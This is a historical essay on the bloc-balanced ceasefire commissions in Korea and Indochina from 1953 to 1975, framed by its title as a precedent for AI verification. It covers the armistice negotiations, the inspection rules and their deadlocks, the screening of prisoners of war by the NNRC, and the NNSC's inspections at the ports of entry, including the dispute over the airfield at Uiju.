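# Bloc-balanced supervisory commissions in Korea and Indochina as precedents for AI verification

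## What the commissions were and how the first one was designed

A ceasefire supervisory commission is an international body that monitors whether the parties to a truce keep its terms. It posts observers at agreed places, receives the parties' own reports on their troops and arms, investigates complaints, and reports its findings. It has no forces to compel compliance. Six such bodies worked in Korea and Indochina between 1953 and 1975. In each, the two rival sides had equal numbers of seats, filled by states that they had chosen or that belonged to their camps, and some of the bodies also included a neutral state. A body with this membership is a bloc-balanced commission.

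| Body | Years | Members | Chair | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), Korea | From 1953; field inspection ended in 1956 | Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia | Rotating | Inspect incoming troops and arms; investigate alleged violations outside the Demilitarised Zone |
| Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission (NNRC), Korea | 1953–1954 | The same four states and India | India | Take charge of prisoners of war who did not go straight home |
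| International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC), one each for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia | From 1954 | India, Canada, Poland | India | Supervise the ceasefires agreed at Geneva |
| International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS), Vietnam | From 1973 | Canada (later Iran), Indonesia, Hungary, Poland | Rotating | Supervise the ceasefire agreed at Paris |

The Soviet Union and the United States divided Korea into occupation zones in 1945. After North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950, a UN Command led by the United States fought for the South, and Chinese troops, officially called volunteers, fought for the North. In Indochina, France and then the United States fought communist-led forces backed by China and the Soviet Union.

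Bloc-balanced commissions appealed to belligerents because they stationed friendly officers in the enemy's ports, where a belligerent could not send its own. They also gave each side some protection at home, since the blocs had equal numbers and the inspectors chosen by the enemy could not adopt a finding alone. The same rule kept friendly inspectors from adopting a finding against the enemy alone. A government that relied on inspection for its safety might have found this unacceptable, but the Americans who negotiated the Korean armistice had largely stopped relying on inspection before they signed.

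### From joint teams to neutral ones

The armistice talks opened in July 1951 and moved in October to Panmunjom, a village between the lines. General Matthew Ridgway commanded the UN forces, and Admiral Joy led their delegation. General Nam Il led the joint delegation of the Korean People's Army and the Chinese People's Volunteers (together, the Northern side). *Truce Tent and Fighting Front*, Hermes's official US Army history of the talks, relies chiefly on American records, so its account of the Northern side's motives is mostly American inference.

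The United States first asked for party-on-party inspection, in which the belligerents inspect each other directly. According to the chapter *The Resumption of Negotiations*, on Korean War Online, Ridgway's first instructions called for a joint armistice commission with observer teams free to go anywhere in Korea. Ridgway scaled this back in the autumn. The Northern side had resisted every suggestion of inspection in territory that it alone controlled. He thought his forces would be secure enough with teams at selected ports of entry, the listed places where troops and arms could lawfully come in. He also feared that the other side would use unlimited access for intelligence. But he would not give up the principle of inspection, which the United States had defended since its talks with Moscow on atomic energy in 1946. In November he estimated that forty joint teams could cover the country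 and asked for authority to break off the talks if the Northern side refused inspection. The Army's chief of staff, General Collins, doubted that inspection would provide security at all and thought the real deterrent was sufficient military power near Korea.

On 28 November Nam Il called joint observer teams "entirely unnecessary". Five days later the Northern side proposed instead that neither side bring any forces, weapons or ammunition into Korea, and that states neutral in the war inspect agreed ports of entry in the rear. In a telegram to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (*Lot 55D128*), Ridgway reported that the North Korean delegate, General Lee, described the neutral body as a "referee", governed only by the armistice and equal in standing to the joint commission. Lee named Poland and Czechoslovakia as acceptable to his side and agreed that Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark also qualified.

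This caught the UN Command unprepared. The Korean War Online chapter describes Joy's staff as "hopeful but cynical". They expected the Northern side to evade inspection behind its lines whoever carried it out, so they thought neutral inspectors might do as well as joint ones. Ridgway objected to an inspectorate independent of the joint Military Armistice Commission, because he thought it would let political matters into a military truce. Washington accepted neutral inspectors on condition that both sides agreed on the states and that the teams answered to the commission. Later in December, some nineteen months before the armistice was signed, Ridgway also asked that the inspectors' tasks be mandatory, because he saw that the Northern side could otherwise block them, which was the design's weak point.

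By then his superiors expected the armistice to be the only agreement on Korea for some time. For security they were preparing a public warning, to be signed by as many allies as possible, that a new attack would bring full retribution. Such a threat would make inspection less important. At the end of December, the American negotiators offered to give up aerial observation, hoping to get limits on North Korean airfields in exchange. The Chinese delegate, General Hsieh, accepted the concession and gave nothing in return.

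The final figures for troop rotation and ports of entry came from bargaining and owed little to any calculation of what inspectors would need. *The Package Proposal*, on Korean War Online, follows the talks meeting by meeting. In December the Northern side offered to let 5,000 men a month rotate. In late January the UN Command asked for 75,000, with twelve ports of entry in the North and ten in the South. By mid-February the UN Command was at 40,000 men and seven ports a side, and the Northern side was at 30,000 and four. About a week later both were at 35,000, but the UN Command wanted six ports and the Northern side five.

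The two sides closed the last gap with a trade over secrecy. The Northern side had begun to insist that inspectors examine all equipment in detail, and Ridgway suspected that it wanted technical intelligence about American weapons. On 15 March 1952 the UN Command offered to settle for five ports if the Northern side dropped detailed inspection, and the Chinese and North Korean officers accepted at once. The Korean War Online chapter remarks that such a quick reversal cast doubt on the demand's sincerity, and the demand may have been only a bargaining chip. The UN Command, which had first asked for unlimited access, had now given up one port of entry to limit how closely inspectors could examine equipment.

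### Whether the Soviet Union could be neutral

The two sides had agreed that the inspecting states must be acceptable to both. The UN Command proposed Sweden, Switzerland and Norway on 1 February 1952. The Northern side responded on 16 February with Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command immediately accepted Poland and Czechoslovakia but rejected the Soviet Union.

General Lee had defined a neutral as a state that had not taken part in the fighting. The nomination of the Soviet Union was hard to fault by that definition, since Moscow had not formally intervened. The Americans had no doubt that it was supplying the Chinese and North Koreans, but their instructions were to play this down. They were to give no reason for the rejection if they could avoid it, and otherwise to cite the Soviet Union's nearness to Korea and its earlier part in Korean affairs. By the beginning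 of March, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet's Nomination As "Neutral"*, the Northern side's spokesman was no longer contesting the rejection but insisted that the UN Command give logical reasons for it.

Washington made two offers to break the deadlock. The first was to drop Norway, which had supported the UN action in Korea, if the other side dropped the Soviet Union. The second was to give up the word "neutral" and let each side appoint any states it liked, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to an openly partisan inspectorate. The Joint Chiefs told Ridgway in March that they objected to designating the Soviet Union as neutral but could accept Soviet officers on the commission. Ridgway opposed Soviet participation in any capacity. The Northern side showed no interest in a partisan inspectorate.

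On 28 April 1952 Joy presented a complete draft armistice that put Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the supervisory commission and did not mention airfields. According to Korean War Online, the two concessions roughly offset each other and left the prisoners of war as the one large issue. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, dates the agreement on two states per side to May.

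In December 1952, the UN General Assembly avoided a second quarrel of this kind by excluding every permanent member of the Security Council from its proposed commission for repatriating prisoners. The resolution, summarised in United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*, called for a commission of four states that had taken no part in the hostilities. It passed by 54 votes to 5. Poland and Czechoslovakia voted against it, though both later sat on the commission that was eventually created.

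Paragraph 37 of the armistice kept Lee's test almost unchanged: neutral nations are those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". The definition sets no conditions on impartiality, alliances or the supply of arms. Its wording alone could not have kept the Soviet Union out; the American veto did that. According to Zala and colleagues, Swiss Foreign Minister Max Petitpierre told his colleagues in August 1952 that the Swiss were "the neutrals of the USA and the UN", meaning of one side in the war. He also thought that Switzerland could hardly refuse, because it justified its neutrality to the world by its readiness to perform such services. The Swiss government made its acceptance conditional on respect for its standing as an impartial member, and was the last participating government to give its final consent, on 13 June 1953.

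### What inspectors could look at

The commanders signed the Korean armistice on 27 July 1953. The Unified Command's report to the United Nations described it as a military agreement between military commanders, meant to make a political settlement possible. The armistice's inspection clauses are in paragraphs 13 and 36 to 50, reproduced in The World and Japan Database's *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953).

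Paragraph 13(c) prohibits troop reinforcements but permits rotation, man for man. Neither side may rotate in more than 35,000 military personnel in a calendar month. Under a second, stricter limit, a side's total arrivals since the armistice may never exceed its total departures, so a battalion must leave before its replacement arrives. Each side reports arrivals and departures daily, place by place, to both the NNSC and the Military Armistice Commission.

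Paragraph 13(d), which the UN Command renounced in 1957, applies the same idea to combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. A side may replace what is destroyed, damaged, worn out or used up, piece for piece, with items "of the same effectiveness and the same type". It must report every incoming shipment and state what became of the items replaced.

Rotating troops and replacement arms could enter only through ten ports of entry, which included railway stations and airfields. In the South these were Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan; in the North, Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju. The NNSC had twenty inspection teams. Ten were fixed, one at each port of entry, and ten were mobile, waiting near the commission's headquarters to investigate alleged violations elsewhere. Every team had at least four officers, half from Sweden and Switzerland and half from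 Poland and Czechoslovakia. A team could split into sub-teams as small as two officers, one from each half.

The commander of each side supplied the teams in his territory with drivers, interpreters and communications, so inspectors depended on the people they were inspecting. The NNSC could bring its own staff instead, but only from its four member states. According to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006), Poland and Czechoslovakia each sent 300 men because they wanted to run their own supply and communications, while Sweden sent 75 and Switzerland 96.

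The March trade over secrecy became paragraph 42(c). It requires inspection thorough enough to ensure that no reinforcing weapons are coming in, but excludes "secret designs or characteristics" of any aircraft, vehicle, weapon or ammunition. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 13(d), because an inspector judging whether a new aircraft has the same effectiveness as the one it replaces needs to know something about its characteristics, and the ones that matter most are likely to be secret. The drafters put nobody in charge of deciding how far an inspection could properly go.

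The two paragraphs also did not require either side to declare what it already had in Korea on the day of the armistice, so an inspector who found a tank inland had no inventory to check it against. Teams could inspect only the ten ports of entry and the places of reported violations. They would learn of anything that crossed the border elsewhere only if the opposing side found out and could name the place. Because the Americans had conceded the point on airfields, the Northern side could lawfully rebuild its runways, although the armistice forbade it to bring in additional aircraft.

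### Requests, ties and reports

On paper, an investigation is easy to start. Under paragraph 28, the Military Armistice Commission, or the senior member of either side acting alone, may ask the NNSC to inspect a place outside the Demilitarised Zone where someone has reported a violation. Paragraph 42(f) obliges the NNSC to investigate "without delay", which is the mandatory wording Ridgway had asked for. The only stated limit is that one side's requests may not use more than half of the mobile teams at once.

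The NNSC still had to decide to send a team, and the armistice had no rule for what happened if it could not decide. Under the quorum rule in paragraph 37, the NNSC could act whenever equal numbers of members from the two halves were present, so one Swede and one Pole were enough. The rule prevented either half from meeting without the other, but it also let the two members from one half stop all business by staying away. Paragraph 37 did not specify how many votes carried a motion, and the armistice gave no chairman a casting vote and named no outside arbiter. The NNSC could adopt its own rules of procedure under paragraph 42(b), but four members split two and two would first have had to agree on a rule for settling splits. By October 1953 the Czechoslovak and Polish members were arguing that one side could reject the dispatch of a mobile team, a reading that Jonsson regards as a clear violation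 of the agreement.

The same difficulty arose later, when teams reported their findings. Paragraph 46 requires each team to report as a whole. One or more officers may add their own reports, but these "shall be considered as informational only". The clause thus allowed a minority report, in which a dissenting member sent findings separate from the majority's, but gave it no official weight. A team with two officers from each side might have no majority, in which case each half's report would be only informational.

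The drafters did guard against the suppression of inspection reports. Under paragraph 47, the NNSC must forward copies of team reports to the Military Armistice Commission without delay, in the original language, and may not hold them back for translation or evaluation. Either side's senior member on that commission can call in an inspector to explain a report, and paragraph 50 lets any member of the NNSC communicate with any member of the Military Armistice Commission. A Swiss officer could therefore get what he had seen at a railway station to the UN Command even if his Polish colleague objected.

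At every level of the system, from the two-man sub-team upwards, a finding needed the consent of someone the accused side had appointed or nominated. The Military Armistice Commission, which the belligerents staffed, could take no final action on a team's report until the NNSC had sent its evaluation, so a deadlock among the four neutrals could hold up both commissions. The Military Armistice Commission had five officers from each side and, under paragraph 25(b), no chairman. In the unlikely event that it found a violation, it reported this to the two commanders, who were responsible for compliance and enforcement under paragraph 17.

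### The joint observer teams

The armistice contains one exception to the need for prior agreement, in the part of the original American plan that survived. Ten Joint Observer Teams served the Military Armistice Commission inside the Demilitarised Zone, a strip four kilometres wide, and in the Han River estuary. Each team had four to six officers, half from each side, and no neutrals. Paragraph 27 allows the senior member of either side to dispatch up to half of the teams that the full commission has not already sent out, without a vote and without asking the NNSC.

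This right was weaker in practice than on paper. In its report to the Security Council, the United Nations Command (1968) wrote that it had repeatedly proposed joint investigations of armed incidents in and near the Zone, and that North Korea had ignored or rejected the proposals, "consistent with their past behavior". This is one belligerent's account of a violent year and does not give North Korea's reasons. Still, it describes the UN Command proposing joint investigations, even though paragraph 27 let it dispatch joint teams. Half of every team consisted of officers from the other side, so a senior member who dispatched a team without that side's cooperation could send only his own half.

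North Korea cannot have refused investigations to keep inspectors off its soil, because all the investigations the UN Command wanted would have taken place south of the demarcation line. After an ambush about three kilometres from Panmunjom on 5 August 1968, while the Military Armistice Commission was in session there, the UN Command's senior member proposed an immediate joint investigation, and the North Koreans declined. The UN Command had gone further on 20 April, after a firefight in the southern half of the Zone, and sent its own members of a joint team to a guard post at two in the afternoon. By its account, the North Korean members did not come, and twenty minutes later North Korean machine guns fired on the post, where the waiting officers were displaying yellow flags identifying them as observers.

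## Prisoner screening in Korea, 1953–1954

The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission (NNRC) dealt with the prisoners of war who refused to go home. Unlike the NNSC, it could break a tie, because India held a fifth vote. India also supplied the chairman and all the guards.

In the armistice talks, China and North Korea had wanted all their captured soldiers back, but the UN Command had refused to return men against their will. China and North Korea replied that the men could not express their will, because organised groups in the UN Command's camps terrorised anyone who asked to leave.

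On 8 June 1953 the two sides signed Terms of Reference for the NNRC, which they annexed to the armistice. According to the text in The World and Japan Database, the NNRC took custody of all prisoners who had not chosen repatriation. For ninety days, the side they had fought for could send up to seven officers per thousand prisoners to explain their right to go home. Representatives of the NNRC's five member states and of the detaining side attended each session. A prisoner who changed his mind applied to a panel of the five states, which ruled by majority vote. After ninety days, the political conference recommended by the armistice took up the question of the remaining prisoners. If it had not settled their future by the 120th day, the NNRC was to declare them civilians and help those who wanted to go to neutral countries.

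Paragraph 24 authorized the NNRC to interpret the Terms and required it to act by majority vote. India's vote would therefore settle any dispute in which Sweden and Switzerland opposed Poland and Czechoslovakia. India's representative was also umpire and executive agent, and Indian troops could carry only the small arms of military police.

Paragraph 3 forbade force or threats "to prevent or effect" repatriation, and any violence against prisoners, but paragraph 7 preserved the NNRC's authority to control the men in its custody. Neither paragraph covered a prisoner who refused to attend an explanation.

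### Who went home

In September 1953 the two sides delivered their prisoners to separate camps in the Demilitarised Zone. The UN Command sent 14,704 Chinese and 7,900 North Koreans to the Southern Camp, and the Northern side sent 335 South Koreans, 23 Americans and one Briton to the Northern Camp. The figures below come from the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission's *The Korean Question* (1954), which contains its interim and final reports. They run to 24 December, the day after explanations ended.

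| | Southern Camp | Northern Camp |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 22,604 | 359 |
| Attended an explanation | 3,190 | 255 |
| Went home after an explanation | 137 | 0 |
| Went home without one | 232 | 8 |
| Died | 33 | 0 |
| Escaped or missing | 14 | 1 |
| Still in custody | 22,188 | 350 |

Only about one in seven men in the Southern Camp attended an explanation, and 4 per cent of those chose to go home. More men went home without attending one, although they usually had to leave their compounds secretly and risk attack by other prisoners.

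The officers' arguments seem to have changed very few minds. All but two of the men who chose repatriation at an explanation session did so the moment they entered the tent. The session helped these men by getting them away from the rest of their compound. A roster check on 31 December had the same effect. Indian guards brought Chinese prisoners out of their tents to compare them with the lists, and more than 130 asked to go home, nearly as many as in all the explanation sessions. Although the Northern side was getting these men back, it protested that the check was a form of screening and would help to legitimise the detention of the rest.

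### Who controlled the compounds

The prisoners in the Southern Camp were already organised under leaders when they arrived. The Custodial Force, India, intercepted letters that pointed to a headquarters in Seoul under South Korea's Provost Marshal, with an American field hospital in the camp as the main channel for messages. The NNRC listed nine suspected murders, four of them in one compound on 12 December. On 1 November, in front of NNRC representatives, prisoners severely beat two Chinese who had asked to go home.

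On 20 September the Czechoslovak member moved that the NNRC break up the prisoners' organisations and separate the "agents and ring leaders" from the other prisoners. Poland supported him. Sweden and Switzerland held that the Geneva Convention allowed prisoners to stay in organised bodies, and that the guards should punish only men they could identify as having committed violence. The Indian delegation sympathised with the motion but thought it impracticable, and the NNRC defeated it the next day. The Swedish and Swiss members later said that the majority who voted against it had "different motives". All five members supported a Swedish resolution to repress violence and punish the guilty.

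India objected largely because it had too few troops. Lieutenant-General K. S. Thimayya, the Indian chairman, had 1,524 effective riflemen on the day of the Czechoslovak motion, and guarding the camps took 1,347 of them every night. The force never had more than 2,818. The Southern Camp had 55 compounds, so close together that a disturbance in one spread to the others. The guards also faced a threat from outside the camps. In early October, South Korea's acting foreign minister wrote of sending troops to drive the "irresponsible" Indians out of Korea.

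### Whether to use force

Explanations began on 15 October, three weeks late, after disputes over the rules and where to put the tents. The next day the Northern side asked for a thousand Korean prisoners from two compounds, but the prisoners refused to come out. The NNRC had authorised the guards to use their weapons only in self-defence or to stop a mass breakout. The Indian commander warned that clearing the compounds would probably cause 300 or 400 casualties, and asked whether he should proceed.

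Poland and Czechoslovakia said that the Indian commander should use force. They argued that he already had his orders, that the Terms obliged the NNRC to bring every prisoner before the explainers, and that a majority was enough to authorise force. Sweden and Switzerland held that the Terms and the Geneva Convention forbade force except for discipline, and they wanted to consult their governments. The Swiss member later warned that his government might have to reconsider its participation. India agreed with Poland and Czechoslovakia on the law, so three of the five members thought force was permissible. But Thimayya would not risk heavy casualties without the support of all five, and the Indian commander called off the operation.

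India thus had the deciding vote on the most important question before the NNRC and declined to use it, mainly because the troops were also Indian. Thimayya could not vote for force and leave another country's soldiers to apply it. He would have had to send his own men into the tents, and India would have been held responsible for any deaths while Sweden and Switzerland disowned the order. In practice, his command of the guards gave those two countries a veto that the majority rule had denied them.

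After 16 October the prisoners' leaders also had a veto, because a compound attended explanations only if its leaders agreed. Thimayya and his officers therefore had to negotiate with them. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused to join the negotiations because they regarded the leaders as agents who represented nobody.

### How ninety days became ten

The Koreans still refused to come out, but some of the Chinese were willing. India, Sweden and Switzerland proposed that the Northern side explain to the Chinese in the meantime. Poland and Czechoslovakia argued that the explaining side had the right to choose which prisoners it spoke to, and they walked out when the chairman put a letter to the vote on 19 October. Although the Terms set no quorum and the three remaining members were a majority of the five, the walkout kept the NNRC from sending the letter. Explanations stopped until 31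 October.

The sessions stopped again in November in a dispute over their pace. A separate Swedish and Swiss report, printed by the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, gives the rate as 182 prisoners an hour on 15 October and 23 an hour on 5 November. By then the Northern side's officers were keeping some men for as long as five hours. The officers could no longer finish a compound in a day, so they asked the guards to keep the men who had attended apart from those who had not. The rules of procedure required this, and Thimayya had promised to arrange it, but the prisoners' leaders refused to let their compounds be divided. The Southern Camp held no sessions between 6 November and 21 December, except on one day.

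In the Northern Camp, South Korean officers began explanations on 2 December, seeing about thirty men a day. The prisoners wanted to argue back, but the officers would not let them, and on 11 December the prisoners stopped attending.

Early in the dispute, the NNRC asked both commands to extend the ninety days to make up for the late start. The Northern side agreed and the UN Command refused. The Polish and Czechoslovak members argued that each side was entitled to ninety days of actual access, and wanted the NNRC to restore the lost time. India accepted that the Northern side had been entitled to the full period and had not received it, but the demand for more time appeared in the interim report only in a footnote, as the opinion of two members. Sweden and Switzerland considered the period to have expired on 23 December, and explanations ended that day.

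### Three accounts of the failure

P. N. Haksar, an Indian official in the NNRC's secretariat, drafted the interim report. The NNRC adopted it on 24 December, with India, Poland and Czechoslovakia in favour and Sweden and Switzerland abstaining. Thimayya signed it for the commission. Three days later, Jan Stenström of Sweden and Armin Daeniker of Switzerland signed their own report and asked Thimayya to attach it to the interim report.

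The majority declined to find that prisoners in the Southern Camp, even those who had attended an explanation, were "completely freed from force or threat of force". It also could not find them free of influence from the UN Command and, in particular, the South Korean authorities. The Northern side had named some 400 prisoners as planted agents, but most members assumed these were genuine prisoners and were willing to separate only men whom the guards had caught in an offence.

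The Czechoslovak member thought the draft too mild. In a statement of 18 December he held that the UN Command had deliberately delivered the prisoners with their organisations intact, and that its own obstruction had stopped the explanations. He attributed the omissions to a wish for a text that all five members could sign, and accepted the draft. The Polish member also accepted it, though he had wanted it to name the agents' "sanguinary dictatorship" as the main cause of failure. With India's vote, the two members secured an official finding against the other side's camps, which they could not have carried in a commission of four, but they had to accept a more moderate text.

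Stenström and Daeniker also described murders, coercion and political organisations in the Southern Camp. They disagreed with the majority mainly about blame, and placed much of it on the Northern side for slowing the sessions and turning down prisoners who were willing to attend. They also believed that an equally strong organisation controlled the men in the Northern Camp, because the men all behaved alike. The majority reported no evidence of such an organisation, but the Swedish and Swiss argument has some force, since the majority had itself remarked on how uniformly the men in the Southern Camp behaved.

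The UN Command's rival account, *The Korean Question* (1954), presents the outcome as a free choice by some 22,000 men. By its count, the Northern side used only ten of the ninety days, persuaded 137 prisoners, and then abandoned any real effort. The dates in the NNRC's reports support the ten-day figure. The claim of free choice is much harder to accept, given the intercepted letters, the killings and the number of men who asked to leave as soon as they were alone. *The Korean Question* also says the NNRC held that using force against the prisoners was unlawful, but only Sweden and Switzerland took that view. The other three members thought the Terms permitted it.

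None of this shows how many of the remaining prisoners would have gone home if they had been free to choose, and the NNRC declined to estimate the number.

### What to do with the rest

By January 1954 the political conference had not met, and the 120 days were due to end at midnight on the 22nd. The UN Command wanted the NNRC to declare the men civilians, as paragraph 11 seemed to require, and Sweden proposed such a declaration. The Northern side, Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the NNRC to keep the men and resume explanations. Thimayya held that the NNRC could not release prisoners who had not received explanations and whose cases the conference had not considered, and that it could not hold them past its term. On 14 January he told both commands that he would return the men to the sides that had delivered them.

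He did this without the agreement of either pair of members. Poland and Czechoslovakia protested. Sweden and Switzerland rejected his reasons and objected to his acting alone, but thought the step reasonable on humanitarian grounds once the NNRC had not accepted the Swedish proposal. On 20 January the guards began to march the prisoners out, and by the early hours of the 21st they had delivered 21,805 to the UN Command. During the handover 104 men sought the guards' protection, and 92 asked for repatriation. That brought the total who had asked for repatriation to nearly 600 of the original 22,604.

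Later on 21 January the NNRC resolved by majority vote that any change in the prisoners' status before explanations and a conference would breach the Terms. Sweden and Switzerland voted against, arguing that the NNRC had no say over men it no longer held. The majority's reading was seriously flawed because it would have let either side keep the prisoners captive indefinitely by delaying the conference. The UN Command maintained that the deadline existed to prevent this. It ignored the resolution and released the men on 23 January. The Chinese went to Taiwan and the Koreans to South Korea.

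Because his troops held the prisoners, Thimayya had been able to end a deadlock in a day without winning a vote. He won a majority the next day, and the Terms gave the NNRC the right to interpret them, but the majority had no effect once the prisoners had left his custody.

The Northern side refused to take its prisoners back. The Indian guards withdrew from the Northern Camp at midnight on 22 January, and the men stayed there until the Chinese and North Korean Red Cross societies received 347 of them on the 28th. In the south, the guards were still sheltering 101 men who wanted to go to neutral countries and refused to return to the UN Command. Fifteen Koreans changed their minds, and the other 86 men, 12 Chinese and 74 Koreans, left for India on 8 February with the first departing troops. The NNRC closed its final report on 21 February, with dissenting conclusions by Sweden and Switzerland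 attached.

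## Inspecting arms and troops in Korea, 1953–1956

The NNSC started work before the NNRC. It first met at Panmunjom on 1 August 1953, five days after the armistice, and its inspectors left for the ports of entry the same month. Its four delegations had about 770 people in total. More than three-quarters were Czechoslovaks and Poles, who ran their own transport and supply.

According to Prokop Tomek's chapter in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (Hays and Polišenská 2018), the Czechoslovak delegation planned to take 102 cars, 25 motorcycles, mobile signals equipment, five light machine guns and 600 hand grenades, plus a pistol and a submachine gun for every man. The plan was for 384 men, but 84 stayed behind because China insisted on a smaller mission. The Czechoslovak government expected a hostile reception in the South and, by Tomek's account, sent the delegation mainly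 to protect Chinese and North Korean interests.

The Swiss brought basic necessities and pistols and, like the Swedes, relied on the two belligerents for the rest. The hand grenades proved unnecessary. In a November 1953 speech, which Zala and colleagues reprint, Foreign Minister Petitpierre said the inspectors were not using their right to carry arms.

### At the ports of entry

A fixed team had to compare what the local command had declared with what passed through the harbour, airfield, goods station or border crossing. It then reported to Panmunjom, where the heads of the delegations discussed its findings.

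In the North there was little to compare. Jonsson cites the Swiss colonel Urs Mueller-Lhotska, who found that only Manpo's railway station and Sinuiju had any traffic, and not much of it. At Manpo the team checked about four transport trains a week. The port of Sinanju had stood idle since the armistice, so the team there could only "show the flag".

Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju, a town on the Yalu river opposite China, on 12 November 1953. The whole team, about thirty people with the interpreters and liaison officers, went to the railway station and saw many boxes of apples. Grafström asked whether they might walk across the bridge as tourists. Their hosts refused twice, explaining both times that there was a border. At a second station the party saw scrap metal on the platform and in open wagons. Other places had no traffic.

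The northern posts were also lonely, and the Swiss rotated their men between the fixed teams, the mobile teams and Panmunjom to share the waiting among them.

Inspectors in the South had far more reported arrivals to check than those in the North. The UN Command reported an average of more than 800 soldiers and eleven combat aircraft arriving each day between the armistice and the end of February 1954. The Northern side declared about 46 soldiers a day and no aircraft.

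### Why the northern figures always matched

The trains at Manpo always matched North Korea's reports exactly because of the inspection procedure. A team had to give two hours' notice of a check. It checked only the transports that the North Korean authorities had announced, and it could not see original documents.

The same officials had therefore arranged both the train and the statement that an inspector compared it with. A match showed that they had been consistent, but gave him no information about unannounced trains or about what had crossed the border elsewhere. An original waybill would have been a better check, because railway staff write it to move goods rather than to satisfy an inspector.

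Inspectors from North Korea's allies do not seem to have been much better informed. According to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, internal Czechoslovak reports complained that false information and poor assistance from North Korea frequently hampered the work. At the NNSC's 37th meeting, the Swedish delegate summed up the results: "In the North, the inspection teams have seen and heard nothing."

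### The declared figures

Selwyn Lloyd, a British Foreign Office minister, gave the two sides' declarations up to the end of February 1954 in a written answer printed in Hansard, the record of Parliament.

| | UN Command | Northern side |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft brought in | 2,434 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft taken out | 2,838 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles brought in | 62 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles taken out | 378 | 0 |
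| Weapons brought in | 8,189 | 1 |
| Weapons taken out | 57,548 | 9 |
| Personnel arriving | 180,364 | 9,836 |
| Personnel leaving | 214,424 | 23,699 |

According to these figures, the UN Command stayed within the armistice's numerical limits. It took out more than it brought in in every category, and about 26,000 of its men arrived each month on average, against a limit of 35,000. The armistice also required each replacement to be of the same type and effectiveness as the item it replaced, but the totals cannot show whether this was done.

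The figures in the northern column are hard to believe. Lloyd pointed out that the Chinese forces in Korea were at least as large as the UN Command's. An army that has stopped fighting and seldom rotates its units may need few replacements, so low figures do not prove a breach. But for an army of that size, one weapon in seven months suggests that the Northern side was not declaring what it brought in.

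The southern figures also had problems. In November 1953 Grafström described the UN Command as notoriously careless with its reports on combat material, and he thought its liaison officers worked badly with the inspection teams. This made the statistics difficult to evaluate, particularly for the Swedes and Swiss. During the first six months the NNSC failed to produce a single joint report on war material.

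### Three ways to stop a finding

Lloyd gave these figures on 3 May 1954, in reply to a question about how the NNSC was being obstructed in North Korea. He described three techniques. The Czechoslovak and Polish members could stop a team from leaving, since a vote of two against two prevented any action. A team that reached the North might not get adequate facilities for inspection. If it did investigate fully, the Czechoslovak and Polish members could still prevent an agreed report.

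Most of his examples concerned the vote. The UN Command believed the Northern side was keeping South Korean prisoners whom it had forced into its own armies. On 29 November and 18 December 1953, and on 18 and 26 January 1954, the UN Command asked the NNSC to investigate particular units. The Czechoslovak and Polish members blocked all four requests. On 9 February the UN Command named places where it thought the Northern side had brought in combat material illegally, and the NNSC replied that it was unable to act.

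Lloyd was putting one side's case. British troops had fought under the UN Command, and he did not mention complaints against the Command or the limits it had begun to place on inspectors the month before. However, remarks by the Swedish representative on the NNSC support Lloyd's account of the blocked votes. Eight days after the request of 9 February, the representative asked his colleagues whether mobile teams should go north only if North Korea admitted a violation. If so, he said, they might as well cancel paragraph 28, which provided for such investigations.

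### The airfield at Uiju

The UN Command made its best-documented request on 12 October 1953, when it asked for a mobile team to inspect the airfield at Uiju, near Sinuiju. Just after the armistice, it had received intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in jet fighters in crates.

Much of what followed is known from the Czech Foreign Ministry's archives. In Hays and Polišenská, Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea and China, describes records he found there of some fifty secret meetings between September 1953 and June 1954. The Czechoslovak and Polish delegates met Chinese and North Korean officers about twice a week, roughly as often as the NNSC met. A Chinese officer usually opened by explaining the situation and telling the delegates what line to take at the next NNSC session.

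At the meeting of 12 October, a Chinese officer whom the minutes name as Bi Ti Lun said the delegates should deny that an inspection was needed and delay the team while the Northern side prepared the airfield. "We need to gain time," he said. He also wanted to avoid giving the other side grounds for a complaint, since the armistice required mobile teams to leave without delay.

The Czechoslovak and Polish members of the NNSC asked how anyone could have transported aircraft in this way and refused to send a team. They argued that one side was entitled to reject a dispatch. They also claimed that the request contained a formal mistake, which the NNSC disproved by checking the original wording. The team finally reached Uiju on the afternoon of 14 October.

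Accounts of what the inspection team saw differ. Lloyd told Parliament that the inspectors, after further delay, had seen "many new combat aircraft" on the airfield. Jonsson, following Mueller-Lhotska, writes that the team inspected the airfield but not its surroundings, and found no crates containing fighters.

Both statements can be true, because fighters might have been standing on the field fully assembled. The rest of Jonsson's account suggests that they were, since it describes an argument about when they had arrived. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the flight log to find out whether the fighters had been there since the war or had arrived after the armistice. The Czechoslovaks then proposed a joint report stating that the fighters had been there during the war. However, only Lloyd calls them new.

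The log was the best available evidence, because there was no inventory from the day of the armistice and an inspector could not tell when an aircraft had arrived by looking at it. According to Jonsson, the base commander immediately refused the request for the log, while Lloyd said that the Northern side had described the log books as unavailable. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign the Czechoslovak text, which would have certified a claim they had not been allowed to test. The NNSC sent no report to the Military Armistice Commission. The UN Command had not proved its accusation, but the Northern side had withheld the record most likely to settle it.

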